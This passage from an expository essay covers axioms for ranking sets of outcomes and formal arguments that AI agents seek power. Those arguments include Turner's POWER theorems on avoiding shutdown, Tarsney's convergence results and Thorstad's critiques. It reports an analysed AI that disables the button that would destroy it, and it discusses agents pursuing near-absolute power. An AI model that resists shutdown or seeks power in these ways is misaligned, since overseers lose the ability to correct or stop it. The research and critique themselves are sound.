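- {5} ≻ {4, 5}, so {1, 5} ≽ {1, 4, 5}, adding outcome 1. The upper half of dominance gives {1, 4, 5} ≻ {1, 4}.
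- So {1, 2, 3, 5} ≻ {1, 4}. If the agent preferred {4} to {2, 3, 5}, adding outcome 1 would give the opposite, so {2, 3, 5} ≽ {4} by completeness.
- {4} ≻ {3, 4}, so {2, 3, 5} ≻ {3, 4}, and adding outcome 6 gives {2, 3, 5, 6} ≽ {3, 4, 6}.
- {3, 4, 6} ≻ {2, 3, 4, 6} by the lower half, so {2, 3, 5, 6} ≻ {2, 3, 4, 6}. But both of these sets tie with {2, 6} by the lemma, which does not need {1, 2} here.

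Removing {1, 2} therefore helps only an agent that applies dominance to one added outcome at a time.

### One goal, some goal or every goal

The set we have to remove depends on the agent's goal, because we number outcomes by how much the agent likes them. If there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and {c} is missing from the domain, an agent can satisfy dominance and strict independence if it likes c best or worst, but not if it ranks c in the middle. The Barberà-Pattanaik proof uses every set except the one that contains only the middle outcome, so it still works when that set is missing.

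Maly and colleagues therefore distinguish several kinds of *orderability*. A collection of sets is orderable for a given goal if some complete and transitive ranking of the sets satisfies the axioms and fits how that goal orders the outcomes. The collection is "weakly orderable" if it is orderable for at least one goal, and "strongly orderable" if it is orderable for every goal. These notions coincide when the collection contains every set, because renaming the outcomes then leaves the collection unchanged.

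With three outcomes and strict independence, their results show what happens when we remove any one set. If we remove a pair or {a, b, c}, the other six sets are orderable for every goal. If we remove a set with one outcome, the other six are orderable for four of the six possible goals. With six outcomes and plain independence, removing {a, b} works if a and b are the agent's two worst outcomes or, by symmetry, its two best, but not if one is the best and the other the worst.

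Someone designing an environment for an agent with a known goal needs orderability only for that goal. Maly is more interested in orderability for every goal, because election organisers must choose a voting method before they see the ballots. A designer who doesn't know the agents' goals is in the same position.

### Sets that form connected pieces

Maly and colleagues look for domains that work for many goals by arranging the outcomes in a graph, which is points with lines joining some of them. The domain contains every set whose members form one connected piece. In one of their examples, each group in a research building must get an unbroken run of rooms along a hall. The group gets every room in its set, but the results depend only on which sets are in the domain, so they also hold when chance picks one member.

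Suppose a robot with worn brakes cannot control exactly where it stops in a straight corridor with six doors. The doors where it might stop are always consecutive, so it has to rank only 21 sets instead of 63. The robot may rank the individual doors in any order, depending on its goal.

A connected graph without loops is called a *tree*. A straight corridor is a tree, and so is one with side branches. Maly and colleagues prove that for every tree, dominance and strict independence are compatible whatever the agent's goal. Their ranking goes through the outcomes from best to worst until it finds a difference between the two sets. A set that contains the outcome beats one that does not. If both contain it, the set in which it has fewer neighbours wins. For a corridor with doors 1, 2 and 3 in that order, this gives:

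{3} ≻ {2, 3} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2} ≻ {1, 2} ≻ {1}

Adding a new worst outcome makes a set worse because it gives one of the old outcomes an extra neighbour. Strict independence holds because, without loops, an added outcome has exactly one neighbour in each of the two sets. If that neighbour is the same in both, its neighbour count rises equally in both sets. If the neighbours differ, neither is in the other set, so the new counts do not affect the comparison.

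Trees can allow large domains. If one outcome has a line to each of the other five and there are no other lines, the domain has 37 sets, made up of the 32 that contain the central outcome and the five that contain only one of the other outcomes. So if every uncertain route carries a risk of the same breakdown, the robot can rank all 37 without conflict.

If we bend the corridor into a ring, strict independence fails for some goals. Suppose there are four doors, and the robot likes each one better than the last as it goes round from 1 to 4:

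- {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1}, so {1, 2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 4}, adding outcome 4.
- {4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}, so {1, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3, 4}, adding outcome 1.

In a straight corridor, doors 1 and 4 are not neighbours, so {1, 4} is not in the domain.

A ring of four doors still works for some goals because it is *bipartite*, meaning we can colour each point red or blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one. Maly and colleagues prove that, with strict independence, the bipartite graphs are exactly those that are orderable for some goal. Ranking sets by their total weight shows why the alternating colours help. Choose a goal that puts every red outcome above every blue one, then give red outcomes positive weights and blue outcomes negative weights. On the full domain, dominance required a middle outcome's weight to be both positive and negative. Here, every neighbour of a red outcome is worse than it, and every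 neighbour of a blue outcome is better, so each weight needs only one sign. For the ring of four, 8 of the 24 possible goals work.

In a ring with an odd number of doors, the robot's preferences cannot alternate all the way round, so some door must have a worse neighbour on one side and a better one on the other. Adding this door to the set containing only its worse neighbour makes that set better, and adding it to the set containing only its better neighbour makes that set worse. If we then add the remaining doors to both sides of each comparison, strict independence makes the whole ring both better and worse than the ring without that door. The Barberà-Pattanaik theorem is the case with three doors.

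Under plain independence, rings of any size become orderable for every goal, but a ring of six or more stops being so if we add a line between two non-neighbouring points. Maly and colleagues used a computer to confirm that two rings of four joined by a line are also orderable for every goal, but proved that they are not if we add the extension rule. The table shows the goals for which dominance is compatible with each form of independence.

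| Graph of the outcomes | Strict independence | Plain independence |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Every goal | Every goal |
| Ring with an even number of outcomes | Some goals | Every goal |
| Ring with an odd number of outcomes | No goal | Every goal |
| Two rings of four that share an outcome | Some goals | Some goals |
| Six outcomes, with lines between all pairs but one | No goal | Some goals |
| Six outcomes, with lines between all pairs | No goal | No goal |

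### Recognising a domain that works

A computer can quickly check whether a graph is a tree or bipartite. But many collections of sets do not consist of the connected pieces of a graph, and Maly shows that the problem is much harder for collections in general.

Part of the difficulty is that the agent's preference between two sets can depend on which other sets are in the domain. Suppose a ranking without ties satisfies dominance and strict independence, and we want to know how it compares {3} with {2, 3, 4}. If the domain also contains {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, the agent has to prefer the gamble:

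- If {3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}, then {1, 3} ≻ {1, 2, 3, 4}, adding outcome 1.
- But {1, 2} ≻ {1}, so {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1, 3}, adding outcome 3, and {1, 2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3} by the upper half of dominance.

If the domain instead contains the mirror images of these sets ({5}, {4, 5}, {3, 5}, {3, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 4, 5}), the agent has to prefer {3}. So the agent's attitude to a gamble depends on which other gambles are in its domain, which is strange.

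Maly uses this effect to translate logic puzzles into collections of sets. A pair of sets represents each true-or-false variable, and the variable's value depends on which set ranks higher. Additional sets force the preferences into a cycle whenever those values break one of the puzzle's conditions. A ranking that satisfies the axioms therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

For one known goal, deciding whether a ranking exists is *NP-complete*, with either form of independence. We can quickly check whether a given ranking satisfies the axioms, but nobody knows a method that always determines quickly whether one exists. Such a method would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

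Deciding whether a collection is orderable for every goal is *Π₂ᵖ-complete*, again with either form of independence. The question has two layers, because it asks whether *for every* goal *there is* a ranking. Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are the hardest problems of this two-layer form. A single ranking no longer proves that the answer is yes, because it covers only one goal, and ten outcomes can be put in more than 3.6 million orders, each a possible goal. Even if a machine could instantly answer the question for any one goal, we would still have to account for all of them.

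Deciding whether a collection is orderable for some goal is NP-complete when strict independence is required. Maly also claims this for plain independence in the abstract, but the paper's table and discussion leave that case open.

These results assume that we have a list of the sets in the domain. An agent's environment is more likely to come as rules from which we would have to work out the list. If a logical circuit describes the domain, even the question about one goal becomes *NEXP-complete*, so no method can answer it quickly in every case.

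These are worst-case results. Maly notes that the proofs use large numbers of outcomes, while many elections have ten candidates or fewer, and that the check is often not urgent. A designer with a small, fixed environment may well be able to run the check.

### The sets in one decision tree

An agent's environment determines how much of the full domain it faces, and we can describe that environment with a decision tree. Unlike the trees above, which have lines between outcomes, a decision tree has outcomes only at its end points.

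In a single decision tree where every end point is a different outcome, each node has a set of outcomes that can still follow it. These sets form the domain. The argument below is derived from these definitions, not taken from the literature.

Any two of these sets are either nested or disjoint. If one node comes after another, every outcome that can follow the later node can also follow the earlier one, so the earlier node's set contains the later node's. If neither node comes after the other, no outcome can follow both, because only one path leads to each end point, and a path through both nodes would put one after the other.

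It follows that independence never applies. Suppose it did, for two different sets A and B and an outcome x that is in neither:

- A ∪ {x} and B ∪ {x} share x, so they are nested. We can assume that the first is inside the second, which puts A inside B.
- B and A ∪ {x} share the members of A, so they must be nested too.
- But A ∪ {x} contains x, which B lacks, and B contains some outcome that is in neither A nor {x}. So they are not nested, which is a contradiction.

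Dominance may apply, but the agent can satisfy it on any domain, for example by comparing sets by their best outcomes and breaking ties by their worst. So in a single decision tree with distinct end points, no goal leads to a conflict, even with strict independence. The domain is also small. If every node before the end has at least two branches, a tree with six end points has at most 11 nodes, and so at most 11 sets.

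The agent might rank whole plans instead of nodes, and independence can then apply. Suppose the robot's battery may go flat, which ends the day in outcome 1. Otherwise the robot reaches a fork, where it can take {4} or the gamble {2, 5}. The plan to take {4} has the possible outcomes {1, 4}, and the plan to take the gamble has {1, 2, 5}. If the robot would prefer {4} at the fork, then under independence it cannot prefer the plan that takes the gamble.

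This does not bring the conflict back. When all the end points are different, independence can apply to plans only in this pattern, in which a chance event leads either to x or to a point where A and B are both available. Outcome x then has the same probability under both plans, so a robot that ranks plans by expected utility satisfies strict independence. It also satisfies dominance, as long as every branch has a positive probability.

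### A hub with seven doors

The conflict can return when different end points lead to the same outcome. Suppose the robot is in a hub with seven doors, one for each non-empty subset of the three possible outcomes. It chooses a door, and chance then picks one outcome from the set behind it. This decision tree has 12 end points but only three different outcomes.

The domain now contains all seven non-empty sets of the three outcomes, so by the Barberà-Pattanaik theorem, no ranking of the doors satisfies both dominance and strict independence, whatever the robot's goal. A ranking can still satisfy dominance and plain independence with three outcomes, but if the hub had 63 doors, one for each non-empty set of six outcomes, the Kannai-Peleg theorem would rule that out too.

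A robot that cares only about parcels still faces the contradiction if it applies dominance and independence to the number of parcels it may deliver, even if outcomes are defined as complete ways for things to turn out. Under that definition, delivering every parcel after using the first door is a different outcome from delivering every parcel after using the second, so all 12 end points are distinct and independence never applies to them. But the robot is indifferent between these versions, so it has no reason to rank a set differently when one version replaces another.

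Closing any one of the four doors that lead to more than one outcome would remove the conflict, whatever the robot's goal. But the robot may encounter the missing set elsewhere. Tarsney observes that expected-utility maximisers choose between branches by a fixed ranking, regardless of their other options, their past choices or the rest of the tree. If an agent that accepts dominance and strict independence also uses a fixed ranking, that ranking has to cover the sets from every tree it might encounter. Trees that produce no conflict on their own could therefore produce one together.

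### When restricting the domain helps

An agent needs this remedy only if it wants a complete ranking that satisfies both dominance and independence. If it can decline bad options, it can reject the lower half of dominance on any domain. If it knows the odds, it may have good reason to violate independence. The remedy is therefore most useful for an agent that must accept whatever option it gets by chance, knows nothing about the odds and faces a limited range of situations, such as the robot with worn brakes in a straight corridor.

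Even for this agent, the reasons for the axioms do not depend on which sets it will face. If a possible flat battery is no reason to reverse a preference between two real routes, the same is true for two imaginary routes. Maly mentions a stricter approach, in which the axioms must hold for *all* sets but the ranking has to be complete only on the domain, and leaves it for future work.

The earlier proofs show that this stricter approach would allow little. The Barberà-Pattanaik proof does not use completeness, so with three or more outcomes, no domain would make dominance compatible with strict independence. The Kannai-Peleg proof uses completeness only to compare {4} with {2, 5}, so with six outcomes and plain independence, a domain could not include both of these sets, even if it contained no others. Restricting the domain helps because it exempts the sets outside it from both the axioms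 and the need for a complete ranking.

An engineer who builds a corridor can decide which sets its robots will face, but a general theory of agents has to cover environments that the theorist doesn't control. Tarsney makes a similar point about formal arguments that AI agents will seek power. Such arguments give only limited support to a general claim if they assume much about the environment. Tarsney's framework allows every finite decision tree over a given set of outcomes, including the hub with seven doors.

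## Power-seeking arguments as rankings of sets

Any formal argument that agents seek power must compare situations by what an agent could bring about in them, so it contains a ranking of sets of options. The power-seeking literature does not seem to use Kannai and Peleg's 1984 axioms, so the comparisons with them here rest only on the definitions.

### Averaging over unknown goals

Turner and colleagues work with *Markov decision processes*, a standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards. A process has finitely many states and actions, and the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. A *reward function* R gives each state a number, and each reward is multiplied by a *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. A *policy* picks an action in every state, and V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the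 best policy for R collects starting from state s.

To measure how well placed an agent is when nobody has specified its goal, Turner and colleagues take an average E over a probability distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

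Suppose the delivery robot is at a depot from which it can move to any of *n* places, where it then stays for good. If it goes to x, it collects γR(x) + γ²R(x) + …, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ) × R(x). The factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of POWER cancels the γ/(1 − γ), so POWER is the reward of the best place on the menu, averaged over reward functions. This is Kreps's formula, with reward functions as the possible future goals.

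If the reward of each place is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, then POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1). If we draw one more such number, the probability that it falls below the best of the first *n* equals that best value. POWER is therefore the overall chance that the extra draw is not the largest of the *n* + 1. Each draw is equally likely to be the largest, so that chance is *n*/(*n* + 1). One option is worth 1/2, two are worth 2/3 and three 3/4.

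Under this distribution, POWER ranks menus by size alone, so it matches the counting ranking and has the same problem with duplicates. If the model represents three parking bays as separate states with independent rewards, the robot's POWER rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

Other distributions over reward functions give other rankings. If only one reward function is possible, POWER becomes the best-element ranking. If the three bays always have the same reward, a menu of all three has no more POWER than a menu of one, and independence can fail as it did for the robot with two roads to the same address. But for any distribution, POWER gives every menu a number, and adding an option that the agent can decline never lowers that number, so the ranking is complete, transitive and monotone.

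### Why most goals favour the larger menu

Turner and colleagues also wanted a result that does not depend on one choice of distribution. Suppose the robot reaches a fork where the left branch leads to {d} and the right branch to {a, b, c}. If a goal gives the four outcomes different values, those values can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. The resulting 24 goals form the *orbit* of the original goal. Each outcome is best under six of them, so 18 of the 24, or 75%, favour the right branch, whatever the four values are.

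The general proof swaps the values of a and d, which turns every goal that favours {d} into a goal that favours {a, b, c}. No two goals become the same one, so at least as many goals favour the larger set as the smaller. The argument works in any environment where the larger set of possibilities contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. It allows a tie, but more goals favour the larger set if it also offers something extra that is uniquely best for some goal.

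Being switched off fits this pattern, because an agent that is off stays in one state forever. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent maximises its long-run average reward and there are at least two other states in which it could remain, most goals make it optimal to end up somewhere else. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possible endings. The result concerns where the agent ends up, so it does not rule out passing through a state on the way.

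A state with more POWER can be the worse choice for most goals. Suppose a robot can enter a building through the lobby or through the office. From the lobby it can go on to the office, from the office it can go on to the laboratory, and it can stay in any of the three. For a very patient robot with independent uniform rewards, the lobby has a POWER of 3/4 and the office 2/3. But entering through the lobby is best only if the lobby is the best place to stay, which is true for a third of goals. For the other two thirds, the robot should enter through the office, because going through the lobby would only delay it. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same numbers to show that it is not true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER.

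### Whose ranking is it?

The 75% probability that the robot goes right at the fork is a forecast by someone who does not know its goal. The robot has one particular goal and ranks menus by their best outcome. Under six of the 24 possible goals, it goes left. Under the other 18, it goes right, but only to get its favourite outcome, and it would rank the right-hand menu just as highly if the other two outcomes were removed.

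*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) distinguishes these two readings. If "most permutations favour going right" is a claim about a particular agent, it has no bearing on what the agent does, because the agent has already taken any uncertainty about its rewards into account. When an outsider makes the claim, it matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the permuted goals.

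The 1984 theorems do not rule out the ranking on either reading. The outsider does not order outcomes from better to worse, so dominance never applies. The robot does, but it picks the outcome itself, so it can reject the lower half of dominance. But treating the outsider's ranking as the robot's would be a mistake, because counting violates the extension rule.

The two rankings can coincide in one case, when an agent does not yet know its future goal but cares now about satisfying it. Such an agent values menus by Kreps's formula. If it also gives the possible goals the same probabilities as the outsider does, it prefers menus with higher POWER, the measure the outsider uses.

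### Agents that do not choose the best outcome

Real systems rarely find optimal policies, so Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, is *retargetable* from a set A to a set B if some fixed permutation turns every setting that makes the procedure favour A into one that makes it favour B.

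In Turner and Tadepalli's first example, a game of Pac-Man ends in death, a cherry or an apple, and the agent picks the ending with the highest value. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned in six ways, and these six settings form an orbit. The agent picks death in two of them and a fruit in the other four. Swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's turns each setting that leads to death into one that leads to fruit, and the four results are all different. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if *n* permutations each turn every setting that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least *n* times as many settings in each orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

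Many procedures meet the condition. One takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Another picks one of the three endings at random regardless of its setting, which makes fruit twice as likely as death. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The random procedure has no ranking of menus, but it still ends up in the larger set more often because that set has more members. So this result has little to do with preferences, and a tendency towards larger sets is not by itself evidence that an agent values options.

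The argument also depends on which outcomes a procedure can be retargeted between. Pressing random buttons, unlike picking a random ending, will usually get Pac-Man killed early. Turner and Tadepalli also discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the first room contains a key and a sword lies a few rooms away. Suppose a learning algorithm can explore that far and is rewarded for the items it holds at the end. If the key is worth more than the sword, it may stay in the first room, but swapping the two rewards makes it leave. An older algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no change of rewards could redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will be easier to retarget and will therefore show stronger tendencies. They add that the results give no cause for concern if an AI shares human interests or is not retargetable.

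### Majorities that go round in circles

The forecasts so far treat all outcomes alike. Suppose instead that training produces three goals equally often:

| Goal | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | a | b | c |
| Goal 2 | b | c | a |
| Goal 3 | c | a | b |

{a} is better than {b} under two of the three goals, {b} is better than {c} under two, and {c} is better than {a} under two. Each comparison is a correct forecast for an agent with a randomly chosen goal, but together they form a cycle. No score for "power" can reproduce them, because a ranking by score is always transitive. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with goals in place of voters. The majority ranking is complete but not transitive, whereas Kannai and Peleg's theorem assumes a ranking that is both.

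If all six orders of a, b and c are equally common, the cycle disappears. An agent comparing menus A and B prefers the one that contains the best outcome in either, and is indifferent if both contain it. Each outcome is the best equally often, so more agents prefer the larger menu than the smaller one. The "most goals prefer" relation is then the counting ranking, which is transitive.

Symmetry no longer protects us when the routes involve chance. Suppose there are again three equally common goals, and each values just one of the outcomes, at 1, and the other two at 0. No outcome is special in this family. The robot can take one of three routes:

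| Route | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| East | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| South | 20% | 40% | 40% |

North beats East for the goals that value a and b. East beats South for the goals that value a and c, and South beats North for the goals that value b and c. Every comparison is two to one, so the ranking is circular again. Averaging avoids the circle because each route is worth exactly 1/3 on average, which makes all three tie.

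Turner and colleagues allow for something like this in a footnote. Their results show that state B is better than state A for most goals, and that state C is better than B for most goals. The two majorities need not contain the same goals, so it does not follow that both comparisons hold together for most goals.

### Rankings that hold for every spread of goals

Tarsney uses finite decision trees instead of Markov processes. The relevant feature of a position in the tree is the set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that the agent can bring about from there. The agent maximises expected utility, and an observer who knows nothing about its goal treats its utilities as random. Tarsney requires only that their distribution treat all outcomes alike, leave every pattern of utilities possible, and give zero probability to indifference between all outcomes.

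A ranking of positions is *weakly instrumentally convergent* if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher of two positions as the lower. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. These claims must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney tests four definitions of having more power:

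| Name | The stronger position offers | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the weaker one offers, with room to spare in all directions | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the weaker one's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, with room to spare in all directions | Strict |

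Staying alive usually satisfies inclusion, because a destroyed agent faces a single lottery and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Interiority gives the strongest result because "room to spare" lets the agent take the best lottery from the weaker position and improve it by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so every agent gains unless it is indifferent among all the outcomes.

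Permuted inclusion is the closest to counting options. If every option leads to one outcome for certain, a relabelled copy of one menu fits inside another exactly when the second is at least as large, so permuted inclusion ranks all such menus by size. Interiority ranks none of them, because an agent that can already get its favourite outcome for certain gains nothing from a larger menu.

Once lotteries are allowed, no definition can rank everything. Tarsney's proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With three, the robot chooses between two positions:

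- In the first, it strikes out one outcome and gets each of the other two with probability 1/2.
- In the second, it picks one outcome to favour, which then has probability 3/5, while the others have 1/5 each.

Suppose the robot is easy to please and values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. The first position is worth 1, because the robot can strike out the bad outcome, and the second is worth 4/5. If the robot is hard to please and values only one outcome at 1, the first position is worth 1/2 and the second 3/5. An agent drawn from a distribution of almost entirely easy-to-please agents will therefore almost certainly choose the first position, and one drawn from a distribution of almost entirely hard-to-please agents will almost certainly choose the second. Both distributions can meet Tarsney's three conditions, so every ranking of the two positions, including a tie, conflicts with some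 permitted distribution.

### Gaps in preference and gaps in knowledge

This incompleteness resembles that of the partial ranking Kannai and Peleg's axioms allow. Both rankings keep the comparisons on which a family of complete rankings agrees. The best-and-worst ranking puts one set above another when a cautious agent and a bold agent both would. Tarsney's notion of convergence requires agreement among all the permitted spreads of goals.

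But the causes are different. Kannai and Peleg consider one agent whose order of outcomes is known, and completeness fails because it conflicts with dominance and independence. Tarsney's proof uses neither axiom. Each of Tarsney's agents has a complete ranking, which includes the two positions in the proof, but the observer doesn't know which agent it is.

The remedies differ too. Learning the agent's goal, or even how common different goals are, would help Tarsney's observer judge which of the two positions the agent is likelier to choose. Knowing how the agent orders outcomes does not remove the 1984 conflict, because the theorem already assumes that order. Tarsney's observer wants to compare positions across all finite trees, so restricting the domain could help here as well, if the observer knows what choices the agent will face.

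Tarsney makes an exception for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Such a position offers every possible lottery, so no expected-utility maximiser prefers anything else. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose the robot's best outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and a position would let it bring about any outcome with 99% probability. That position is worth at least 0.99. If the robot can otherwise expect 0.6, it should accept a risk of up to about 39% of the worst outcome to reach that position. If it can already expect 0.95, it should accept only about 4%.

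The forecast is therefore strongest for an AI that has a realistic chance of controlling nearly everything and is otherwise badly off. It is much weaker in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want. Absolute power also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's.

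### Agents built to increase options

The accounts so far predict what agents with other goals will do, but some researchers have made options the goal. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined *empowerment* as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state that results. If each action always leads to the same state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Eight reachable states give 3 bits, and larger sets always rank higher, as in the counting ranking. If an agent's only two actions lead to the same coin toss, its empowerment is 0 bits, because the result reveals nothing about which action it took.

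Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires choosing how many steps ahead to look, and that in some environments the answer keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. Empowerment can also give the same value to two positions with equally many final states when one of them offers more control over the path to those states.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI whose objective is to preserve and increase the power of *humans*. They measure it by the effective number of goals that a person can reach. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the measure from axioms. One requires that the labels of goals make no difference. Another, an independence axiom, requires that a goal which is equally attainable in two situations not affect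 which situation gives the person more power. With some further axioms, a person's power in bits must be

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, adding up over all possible goals g.

C(g) is the chance that the person attains goal g, discounted for delay, and ζ is a number above 1, with a suggested value of 2. Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits. As with Pattanaik and Xu's axioms for freedom of choice, neutrality and independence lead to counting. The exponent ζ gives less weight to unreliable options. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in all, gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

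The measure stops being a simple count when people make mistakes. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. With *k* options they succeed with probability 10/(*k* + 9), so their effective number of goals is *k* × (10/(*k* + 9))² when ζ is 2:

| Options on the menu | Chance of getting the one they want | Effective number of goals |
|---|---|---|
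| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 58.8% | 2.768 |
| 9 | 55.6% | 2.778 |
| 10 | 52.6% | 2.770 |
| 20 | 34.5% | 2.38 |

Nine options are best, in line with a general formula that Heitzig and Potham prove. The AI would therefore avoid overwhelming people with choices, unlike an AI that maximised empowerment. As a ranking of menus, the measure violates monotonicity, because adding a tenth option makes the menu worse. It also violates plain independence. A menu of nine options ranks above a menu of eight, but adding the same new option to both reverses the ranking, because ten options are worse than nine. Heitzig and Potham's own independence axiom still holds, because it concerns the chances of attaining goals, and the new option changes all of those chances.

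This AI does rank menus, but they are other people's menus, and it neither knows nor guesses what those people want. Its concern for their options can still give it a reason to protect itself. In one situation that Heitzig and Potham analyse, the AI usually leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently remove the help that gives a person more options. They call for thorough independent testing of the whole approach, including how finely the AI's model of the world divides things up. In the 2025 version, they had already warned against treating each final state as a separate goal, partly because the measure would then run into the problem of duplicate options and behave badly when the model becomes more detailed.

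The next table compares these accounts for menus whose options are guaranteed outcomes. In every row except the last, the agent choosing from the menu is reliable.

| Account | How it ranks menus | Complete | Transitive | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with one known goal | Best outcome | Yes | Yes | Plain only |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | Number of options | Yes | Yes | Strict |
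| POWER, any distribution | Kreps's formula | Yes | Yes | Can fail |
| "Most goals prefer", any mix of goals | Majority | Yes | Can fail | Can fail |
| Tarsney's inclusion | Larger menu, if it contains the other | No | Yes | Strict |
| Tarsney's permuted inclusion | Number of options | Yes | Yes | Strict |
| Empowerment | Number of options | Yes | Yes | Strict |
| Heitzig and Potham, with human error | Number of options, up to a point | Yes | Yes | Fails |

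Only the last account allows an extra option to be harmful. Each of the others either violates the lower half of dominance or has no ranking of outcomes for it to apply to.

### Is an option worth pursuing?

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence*, as Thorstad does, that an agent need not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Larger menus can also have downsides, such as making others resentful. Gallow adds that if we define power as an ability to pursue one's ends that has no downsides, it is trivially true that power is useful, just as birthday candles with no downsides would be.

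Gallow then draws an agent's desires at random and asks which choices become more likely than chance. With *n* available acts, an act counts as favoured if its probability is above 1/*n*, which can still be well below one half. Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires and having more choices later. The last result is close to the theorem of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival, resources or power in the ordinary sense. For example, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk quickly has no reason to gather resources first.

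Tarsney replies that simple results can still matter. If one position is stronger in the sense of interiority, every agent with a real preference will give up something or take some risk to reach it. This answers the charge that the results are trivial, but it sets no minimum on how much the agent will give up or risk, and whether power-seeking is dangerous depends on that amount. Thorstad objects that the argument for catastrophe depends on agents pursuing power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and keeping options open is a much weaker aim. In discussing Gallow, Thorstad also notes that removing humans might close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

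Other recent objections concern goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that power-seeking arguments need an account of what "promoting" a goal means. The formal versions supply one by measuring promotion by expected reward or utility, though that choice is open to dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. This matters for Tarsney's results, which assume that agents are certain their utilities will not change.

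Thorstad challenges the counting most directly by replacing the single state of being switched off with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland has 97 states in which the agent could stay and the waking world has three, the symmetry argument implies that 97% of goals favour Dreamland. Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but then a designer can make an AI safe by offering it Dreamland. Or they could say that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep as much the same. In that case, the number of states doesn't predict what agents will do, and the fact that being switched off is a single state doesn't make it less attractive.

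The second answer is better. Under Kreps's formula, the Dreamland states, like parking bays of equal value, are together worth no more than one of them alone. With four independent values, one for Dreamland and three for the waking world, Dreamland is best only a quarter of the time. But this calculation requires knowing which states tend to have similar values, and the symmetry argument was attractive because it seemed not to require this.

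Thorstad also imagines an AI that can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we permute the correct moral values of these four acts, 18 of the 24 possible goals rank a harmful act highest. These are the same numbers as at the robot's fork, but nobody would conclude that an AI with even moderate moral understanding has a 75% chance of harming her, because its designers did not choose its values at random.

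Turner and colleagues agree that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI seeks power would be alarming, but offers no argument that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. No condition on the ranking of sets determines how often training produces goals that favour power.
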